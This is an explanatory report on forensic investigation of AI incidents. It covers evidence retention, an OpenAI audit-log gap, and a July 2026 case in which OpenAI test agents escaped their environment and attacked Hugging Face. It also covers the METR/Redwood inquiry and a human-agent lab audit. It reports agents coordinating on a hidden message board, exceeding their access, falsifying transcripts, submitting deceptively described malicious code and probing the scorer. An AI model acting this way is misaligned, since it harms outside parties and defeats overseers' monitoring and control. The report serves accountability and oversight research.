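Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, starting with the most short-lived:

1. The processor's memory while the model computes a response
2. The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents
3. Messages in transit to and from tools
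4. The working memory of the server and harness
5. Saved logs of requests and responses
6. The documents that the agent can search, which people may later edit
7. Saved records of tool use and the agent's long-term memory
8. The trained model
9. The training data and its history

They advise collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. For the first three items, this mostly means having a recorder in place before the incident, because the evidence can vanish as soon as the request ends. The last two can survive for years, but the developer usually holds them.

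White-box access lets an investigator examine the trained model and its training data. Grey-box access covers logs, prompts and tools but not the model's internals, and black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, with white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The regulator sees only a harmful pattern, and then learns that the provider has updated the model. The case report gives the provider's finding high confidence, the firm's medium and the regulator's low.

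That ranking makes sense if everyone is honest, but the provider also has the most to lose from the finding, and another provider might prefer to blame the firm's documents. An outsider would need a way to confirm which model produced the harmful behaviour, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as an unsolved problem.

### OpenAI's missing audit events

An audit log run by a major AI company can fail for months without the company noticing. OpenAI's API Platform lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, and the platform's audit log records administrative actions, such as creating the keys that give programs access. OpenAI (2026) explains that in November 2025 it split a large service into smaller ones. One of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish audit events, so it dropped those events.

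An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in audit events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem, and deployed a fix a little over two hours later.

The fault affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of keys, users and projects. OpenAI set out to rebuild many of the entries from other data, but it had permanently lost the record of who performed each action and from which IP address. For six of the types, it could recover only the latest update to each item.

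An undated forum post, *Service account API keys silently disappearing*, describes how such a gap looks to a customer. A key had stopped working twice, and the audit log contained no deletion event although logging was on. The post doesn't establish that the fault at OpenAI was the cause.

A regular test event from each service, like the heartbeat suggested for the exoskeleton's recorder, could have exposed this failure. A hash chain would not have, because the events that reached the log would still have formed a valid chain. OpenAI has since added alarms for unexpected drops in each type of event, and said it was adding a second place to store the identity of whoever took each action. It advised affected customers to check their identity and change records, which could serve as the second record that OpenAI's log lacked.

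### Retention, privacy and zero-retention contracts

Evidence can also be lost through scheduled deletion. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies, unless the law required otherwise. The 30-day default is much shorter than OpenAI's audit gap, which apparently lasted about three months. Manji had no transcripts on his computer from the project's first eight weeks because Claude Code, the coding agent his company used, deletes them after about 30 days.

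Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a default period that developers can extend if an incident needs investigation. The extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the logs are deleted. They also suggest keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. This longer period applies whether or not anyone notices a problem.

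Longer retention exposes more private information. NovaFabric stores full prompts and responses at every capture setting, although under its own design rules this should be opt-in. Its scan for secrets misses passwords and most personal data, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili recommends a separate masking tool. An experimental feature encrypts a person's data and later destroys the key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the sealed record intact. This feature doesn't cover every kind of file. A legal hold, which preserves evidence for a case, blocks all such erasures while it is active, even for people unconnected with the case.

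Another option is to store only a hash of sensitive content. An investigator can then check whether a copy obtained elsewhere is genuine, but can't read or replay the content without that copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests limiting access by role. Developers could see detailed records, while a person affected by an action would see only the part that concerns them. Limiting access this way protects privacy without destroying evidence, provided the operator enforces the limits.

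OpenAI and Anthropic also offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they normally store none of the customer's data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible without this data, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Such a contract is reasonable for a hospital or law firm that can't let confidential material accumulate at another company.

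The customer can still keep its own transcripts, but it may then hold the only copy. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of the model calls matched the independent ledger exactly, so a provider's copy can serve as a second record. A provider that deletes the text could keep a signed, timestamped hash of each exchange, which would still allow a partial check of the customer's copy. The customer's contract would have to allow this, and the hash would be useful only if the customer kept the original.

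## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them used a shared server as a message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

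The agents' messages and much of their reasoning survive. The public record contains far less about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, although staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack.

### What staff saw

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, is the main source on the human side. It gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
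|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed the night before, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, saved its storage and built a replacement |
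| 7 July | | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert led back to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored with an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face again |

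The repairs in early July dealt with the server but not with the agents' behaviour. By 8 July, one day after the restart, agents had a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face's main systems ran from 11 to 13 July, so the alert on 19 July came too late to prevent it. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

The two companies had spoken on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a customer who might have lost data. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. These matches linked the two inquiries. If Hugging Face had the server name by 17 July, asking whether OpenAI could be the source might have linked them three days earlier.

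### Where the failures lay

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope or unethical, then carried on because other agents were doing it or because it might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered warning a human, and none of them went on to warn one.

Staff made at least two decisions that let the agents continue. On 27 June, on-call responders advised against stopping a run even though they had traced the message board to it. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that an intruder had controlled the server. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

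Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen a message board in late May, and responders had seen one in June. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart, but if these leaders approved it, they were judging whether the system was safe without knowing that agents had used it to coordinate.

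These failures probably contributed to one another. Part of the research model's training took place while an earlier message board was available. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs used to produce the model. Acting on the observation in late May might therefore have changed how the agents behaved in July, so an apparent technical fault may partly result from a failure to follow up a warning.

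The tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and a task in this group was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. These tasks may have mattered partly because agents spent longer on them, since OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

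The attack fits the definition of an interaction failure. Agents that kept to their tasks would have done no harm under the same supervision, and halting the tests on 27 June until someone understood the message board would probably have prevented the July attack. But this classification depends on what counts as the machine "as specified", as it did with Uber's software in Tempe. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, so some of the misconduct extended behaviour the company wanted.

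OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. This may explain the misbehaviour, but it leaves open why nobody stopped the agents.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI paid no fee but supplied about $400,000 in computing credit.

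The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. How far did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how OpenAI handled the incident. The agreed dates were 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore didn't examine the May warning, the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, or the events of 19 July.

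OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could trace only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

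OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the others to a particular agent. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Without the messages to check the transcripts against, they might not have discovered how much the first set left out.

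About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had caused. A transcript is therefore weaker evidence when the agent it describes can influence the system that writes it, which strengthens the case for a second record that the agent can't access. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious, but careful falsification would be harder to notice.

OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Those logs may differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither team explains the discrepancy. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

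The two teams also describe the motive differently. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the reason to attack if OpenAI is right, but it would do less than removing impossible tasks if Wijk and colleagues are right. Their account is more convincing because they could trace how plans developed on the board, although they relied on AI systems to read most of the evidence.

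Judged against the five kinds of record, the evidence is again much better for the machine than for the people:

| Kind of record | Available | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Messages and files on the board | Some communication through other services |
| The machine | Transcripts with written reasoning | The main model, its training data, exact times for individual actions |
| The displays | That alerts went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | What the alerts showed staff |
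| The people | Dates of the main decisions | Why on-call staff let the run continue |
| Authority | On-call staff's advice not to stop the run | Who could overrule them, and who approved the restart |

The missing times made it harder to establish who had influenced whom. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

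### AI systems as readers of evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and rated the importance of what they found. Others followed up the most striking examples and wrote summaries. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and checking a passage often required a lot of context.

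Some errors were ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Search wording also greatly affected the results. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

More worryingly, the AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

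A second opinion doesn't help much if both analysts have the same bias. Here the AI analysts also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no outright lies by the analysts, but they weren't confident they would have caught any. Reading about agents that helped each other might even have encouraged an analyst to do the same.

The count of agents on the board is more reliable than the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. The count comes largely from text searches that someone else could repeat. The finding on deception depends on an AI analyst recognising and reporting it, so the true figure could be higher. An early search for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts, which the investigators found only through follow-up work.

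Future investigators could measure this weakness by planting transcripts of known misconduct among the real ones and counting how many the analysts report. They could also use a model from another developer, which might have the same blind spots but would not be judging copies of itself. People would still have to read a random sample of the transcripts, because a sample chosen by the analysts would reproduce their bias.

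Giving up AI analysts is hardly practical for an investigation this large. Wijk and colleagues thought that a capable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that no team could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

### A model nobody could rerun

The investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

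Questioning the model might have revealed little. A new copy would have no memory of July, so any explanation it gave would be a guess based on what the questioner showed it. Losing the ability to rerun the model mattered more. Investigators could, for instance, have given it the same tasks without the impossible ones, or restarted it from a recorded run just before it found the board. Repeating each version many times would have shown how much the tasks, the board and the instructions each contributed to its behavior.

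Without such reruns, the evidence shows what the agents did but leaves the causes uncertain. An agent's statement that it was continuing because others were is a clue, but the agent might have attacked Hugging Face even if the others had not. The transcripts alone also don't show how close the agents came to doing something worse.

OpenAI had good reason to withdraw a model that had just attacked another company. But it kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still run it on machines isolated from the internet. OpenAI would have to treat the model as evidence as well as a hazard. It would also need to preserve the original harness and settings, because the same model can behave quite differently when these change.

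### Turning the incident into tests

OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research.

This suggests that the July agents' settings mattered a great deal. But the harness and the prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Testing all four combinations of harness and prompt would show this. OpenAI also gives no starting rate and doesn't name the models it tested. If 5% of 20,000 agents originally tried to break out, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

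A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after another incident, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute agreed that newer models behaved better than the one involved, but disagreed on whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's evaluation, especially if later models learn about the Hugging Face attack from their training data.

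In its other test, OpenAI ran auto-review on a set of transcripts from the attack. Auto-review is a second model in Codex that checks certain risky actions before they happen and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

This partial replay works without the withdrawn model, but it can't show what an agent would have tried after the reviewer blocked it. These agents were unusually persistent, so they might well have tried another way. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it used or how often the reviewer flags harmless work. The false alarm rate matters because a reviewer that constantly raises false alarms would also catch the attack, but staff would soon stop paying attention to it.

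A correct alarm does not help if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI says that its new monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had studied the incident and then improved its detection of this kind of behaviour.

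The accompanying change to procedure may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody responds, and plans to define who makes such decisions and which teams must be told. A drill with a realistic but harmless alert could test whether this works, including whether the warning reaches the leaders who missed it in July.

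### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics objected to calling the inquiry independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, chose what data to hand over and could redact any non-public information. It also supplied the model that did the analysis and the credit to run it. An outside investigator that wants to be invited back has an incentive to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident.

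Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. They wrote that these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also noted that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had twice invited them back to study more data.

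METR has some other protections. OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR relies on donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't avoid.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI included over 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. Readers have to trust the paraphrases of the rest, and the investigators themselves weren't sure they had understood some of those extracts.

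The published findings include the false entries in transcripts and an account of the motive that differs from OpenAI's, so they don't look like the work of people protecting the company. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which disappointed him because he thought it lacked self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture.

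The critics' objection to the inquiry's scope is stronger. The inquiry could not examine OpenAI's response, so the company's account of the warnings and who knew about them has had no comparable public check. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The inquiry was reasonably independent in its conclusions about the agents, but it had no independence in deciding whether to investigate the staff.

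### METR's call for routine investigations

On 28 July, just before its investigators arrived at OpenAI, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted, which can be compared with what the investigators got:

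| What METR asked for | What the OpenAI inquiry provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, about the agents and the data |
| Searches of training data for earlier examples | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

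METR accepted that shorter investigations could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry did that, but it was not the root-cause investigation that METR had in mind. OpenAI later searched its own training records and reported that cheating had increased during training. OpenAI's plan of action doesn't commit it to inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic at first blamed operational failures rather than the models' alignment. Anthropic's later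 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also cited motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to take harmful actions.

Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for an outside inquiry by METR, it found another set of transcripts, of sessions with internet access, containing a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which identified only the same four incidents as serious. This is encouraging, but four known cases are a weak test, because a method that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

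Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate these incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much closer to METR's proposal than OpenAI's terms were. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November, but METR doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December.

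METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic in the meantime, but neither investigated these incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

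METR was at least able to disclose those redactions and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers can see where they are taking its conclusions on trust. In an incident investigation, the same arrangement would prevent outsiders from checking why a failure happened, even if the investigators had seen everything they needed.

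## An audit of every message in a human-agent laboratory team

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in which one scientist and a team of AI agents worked together in writing for more than 50 hours. The study kept the messages from both sides, whereas the public record of the July attack mainly covers the agents. AI models then went through all 4,794 messages to establish who had proposed, decided and corrected what. The experiments succeeded, so the audit covers the ordinary mistakes a team makes and catches as it works.

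### The team

The experiments mainly mapped a film of microscopic rods, which pack together either lying down in layers or standing up in a hexagonal pattern. X-rays scatter differently from each arrangement. The team measured one spot at a time and used the results so far to choose the next spot.

The scientist set the goals in plain English and often changed them during a session. Five agents, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did the rest:

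- The lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for the others.
- The operator agent moved the sample and took the X-ray images.
- The analyst agent turned each image into measurements.
- The steering agent used a statistical model to choose where to measure next.
- The writer agent produced live plots and reports.

The agents used established scientific software for the calculations and instrument control, and wrote their own code around it. The lead agent sent about 70% of the messages. The scientist sent between 16% and 19%, but these messages were so short that they made up less than 1% of the text.

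### How the audit works

The audit produces what Luthra and colleagues call decision-level provenance. Provenance is the recorded chain showing who proposed, decided, corrected or carried out each thing, and here every link in the chain points to a particular message or code change. The pipeline has five steps:

1. **Label the messages.** Two raters label the purpose of each message, such as an idea, a decision, a finding, a correction or a question. They don't see who sent it, so they can't assume that the scientist's messages are decisions.
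2. **Extract the events.** One message may contain several contributions. Two separate passes list every idea, decision, finding and correction in the messages that seem to contain any. The pipeline keeps an event that both passes found. If only one found it, two of three verifiers must confirm it.
3. **Link them.** The pipeline links a decision to the idea it takes up or the finding it relies on. It links a correction to the message that made the wrong claim, the message in which someone caught the problem, and the message reporting the repair. Two of three verifiers must accept each link.
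4. **Find out how things ended.** The pipeline searches forward from each idea and correction to see whether the team adopted, declined or repaired it, and whether anyone later reversed that. Again, two of three verifiers must agree.
5. **Trace decisions into code.** The transcripts keep the old and new text of edits that agents made with their editing tools. Three verifiers assess whether an edit carried out a decision and whether a later finding came from that edit.

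In the second experiment, for instance, the scientist noticed that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent asked the analyst agent to compare it with neighbouring measurements. The analyst's first script missed the peak, but the agent saw it in a plot and wrote a second script that located it. The team then used the peak to find the edge of an unusual region of the film. A final report might have credited the discovery to the second script, even though the scientist had noticed the possible peak first.

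The repeated checking is worthwhile because a single pass by an AI model can find things that aren't there. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. The first pass flagged 29,896, but a second pass rejected almost half of them for lack of evidence. Sometimes the first pass had flagged behaviour as wrong although the developer had never complained.

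All the raters and verifiers in the X-ray audit are Claude Opus 5.5, so they may share the same bias even though their instructions are worded differently.

### Who made, caught and fixed the errors

The audit found 392 corrections. The table gives shares of each experiment's corrections, and the specialist agents are all those except the lead.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
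| Number of corrections | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| The scientist introduced the error | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| The lead agent introduced it | 61% | 45% | 45% |
| A specialist agent introduced it | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| The scientist caught it first | 20% | 9% | 18% |
| The lead agent caught it first | 47% | 41% | 48% |
| A specialist agent caught it first | 33% | 51% | 34% |
| Two or more participants took part | 61% | 68% | 59% |
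| One participant introduced, caught and fixed it | 13% | 7% | 9% |

The pipeline found no message that introduced the remaining errors. Between 32% and 41% of corrections needed no repair, because only a mistaken belief had to change. The scientist reported just one repair in all three experiments, to the program connecting the agents to the instrument.

These figures don't show who was most prone to error. Per 100 messages, the scientist introduced about three errors, the lead agent six and the specialists 22. Per word, however, the scientist had the highest error rate by a wide margin, since the scientist's 21 errors came from very little text. The participants also did different work. The scientist asked most of the questions, and a question is less likely to contain an error than a report of a measurement.

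Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most of the errors were slips, out-of-date information or rough estimates. They included the wrong data folder, a value off by a factor of ten, and a statement that the team had collected no data when the files were already on disk.

The scientist more often noticed results that made no physical sense or didn't serve the goal. In one case the measurements had drifted towards the standing rods when the aim was to study the lying ones, and the agents traced this to a bias in how they chose positions. In another, the analysis reported rod orientations at places where the data contained no valid peak. The scientist also questioned one odd orientation, and the lead agent found that it came from using the wrong image. In each case the scientist raised the problem first, often after looking at the writer agent's plots, though the agents might have found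 these faults eventually.

In the second experiment the specialists caught more errors than anyone else. Luthra and colleagues suggest this was because the lead agent's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, was only a fifth as large as in the other experiments. Claude Code had to condense the agent's history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others, and the specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs. If this explanation is right, many of the errors that the table assigns to the lead agent are partly due to the harness's configuration.

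The last two rows of the table are easy to misread. A correction that involved several participants does not necessarily mean the error was an interaction failure. When the scientist gave the wrong folder and the lead agent noticed, the scientist alone had made the mistake, and teamwork was involved only in correcting it. At least two-thirds of the joint corrections involved only agents, and the scientist introduced or caught only about a fifth of all errors.

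The 7% to 13% in the last row leaves out mistaken beliefs that needed no repair. It also leaves out cases where an agent reported an error and its repair in the same message, because those repairs are credited to nobody. The participant who introduced an error was also the first to catch it in 25% to 39% of cases, which is a better guide to how often participants corrected themselves.

### A setting that had no effect

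In the third experiment, an error survived a check. The team had set the minimum step, the smallest distance between two measuring positions, to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw in the writer agent's plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the steering agent then corrected the code that should have applied the new value.

The setting really was 0.01 mm, as the lead agent said, so anyone checking the message against the settings would have found that they matched. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, shows the limit of such checks using scientific reports with known faults. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their data or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared everywhere. An AI auditor from a different company than the model that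 wrote the reports flagged 23 of those 25.

However, a short script could have detected the fault with the minimum step without an AI auditor or a scientist. The operator's program logged every position, so the script could have compared the actual spacing with the setting. On a two-dimensional grid with 0.01 mm spacing, only about one position in 25 also falls on the 0.05 mm grid, so a few such positions in a row would have been suspicious. Luthra and colleagues recommend automatic checks for operational faults like this one and human judgement for scientific interpretation.

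It is less clear who introduced the error. The pipeline looks for the message that made a wrong claim, so it could select the lead agent's confirmation even though the fault lay in the steering agent's code. Someone deciding what to repair would need the code as well as the messages. The error may have done little harm. The X-ray beam was 0.1 to 0.2 mm wide, so neighbouring measurements overlapped heavily at either spacing.

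### Reasons that saved files don't contain

The data files that laboratories routinely keep reveal a good deal about what happened. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tested how much they could reconstruct from about 118,000 records that an atomic force microscope saved between 2023 and 2026. This instrument maps a surface by moving a fine probe across it. The researchers recovered the order of the measurements, many changes of settings and probable changes of probe, but not the reasons for the operators' choices.

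The gap is clearest in retries. In sessions that people appeared to have run by hand, nearly a third of the measuring time went to re-imaging the same area with different settings. Each retry suggests that someone found the previous image inadequate, but the files don't record that judgement. The files also don't record whether a person or a program was in control, so Kalinin and colleagues had to infer this from timing, since automated measurements tend to follow a regular rhythm.

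They propose recording decisions as they happen. For an AI system, the record would include the goal, the evidence, the options the system considered, its choice, any human override and the outcome. They think it impractical to ask people to explain every turn of a knob, so for people they would record only the reasons for important choices, such as stopping an experiment.

The X-ray team produced much of this record without extra work, because the scientist had to write to the agents to get anything done. Between 44% and 52% of all decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence, and an archive of images and settings would show few of these connections. But the messages contain only the reasons participants stated, and a scientist who types a short instruction may not give any.

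Process records also help an auditor find faults in finished research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors looked for four kinds of fault, including selective reporting of results, in research by automated systems. They identified all four much more accurately when they had the logs and code than when they had only the final paper.

### Whether other readers would agree

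Luthra and colleagues tested their labels against two human annotators and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each label 90% of messages as containing interpretation. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Tang and colleagues' categories were also very uneven, so they reported simple percentages instead.

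| Question for the raters | Pipeline and humans | The two humans | Pipeline and OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the message's main purpose? | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Does the message contain interpretation? | 0.16 to 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.53 to 0.88 |
| Is the contribution operational, or about method and science? | 0.65 (one annotator) | Not reported | 0.91 |

The first row is less worrying than it looks, because the sample deliberately included difficult messages and the pipeline agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The second row casts doubt on one of the study's main figures, that 61% to 67% of messages involved interpretation or judgement. The models counted a message if it contained any interpretation, while the humans tended to count it only if it was mostly interpretation.

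In every row, the models from different companies agree with each other more than with people. They may follow written definitions more faithfully, or they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that AI judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, but could not determine whether the cause was literal reading, shared training or disagreement among the human raters.

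In the strictest test, a whole chain passes only if every link is right, including who gets credit for each step. The two OpenAI models checked all 392 correction chains; one accepted 84% and the other 79%. When Luthra and colleagues counted only chains that both models accepted, the share of corrections with two or more participants hardly changed, at 58% to 70%, but the share of decisions that drew on someone else's input fell to between 37% and 46%.

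A human annotator checked 34 randomly chosen chains and rejected eight. The published totals imply that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all eight and GPT-6 Astra accepted seven, so the strictest test would have accepted seven chains that the annotator rejected. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and the annotator may have been wrong about some chains. But the result suggests that a second company's model adds less protection than its high agreement rate implies, at least for deciding who deserves credit.

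The human check wasn't fully independent either. The paper identifies its annotators only by initials, which match those of two of its authors. The main auditor also came from the same company as the agents it audited. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. The AI analysts of the July attack tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about.

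### Errors that nobody caught

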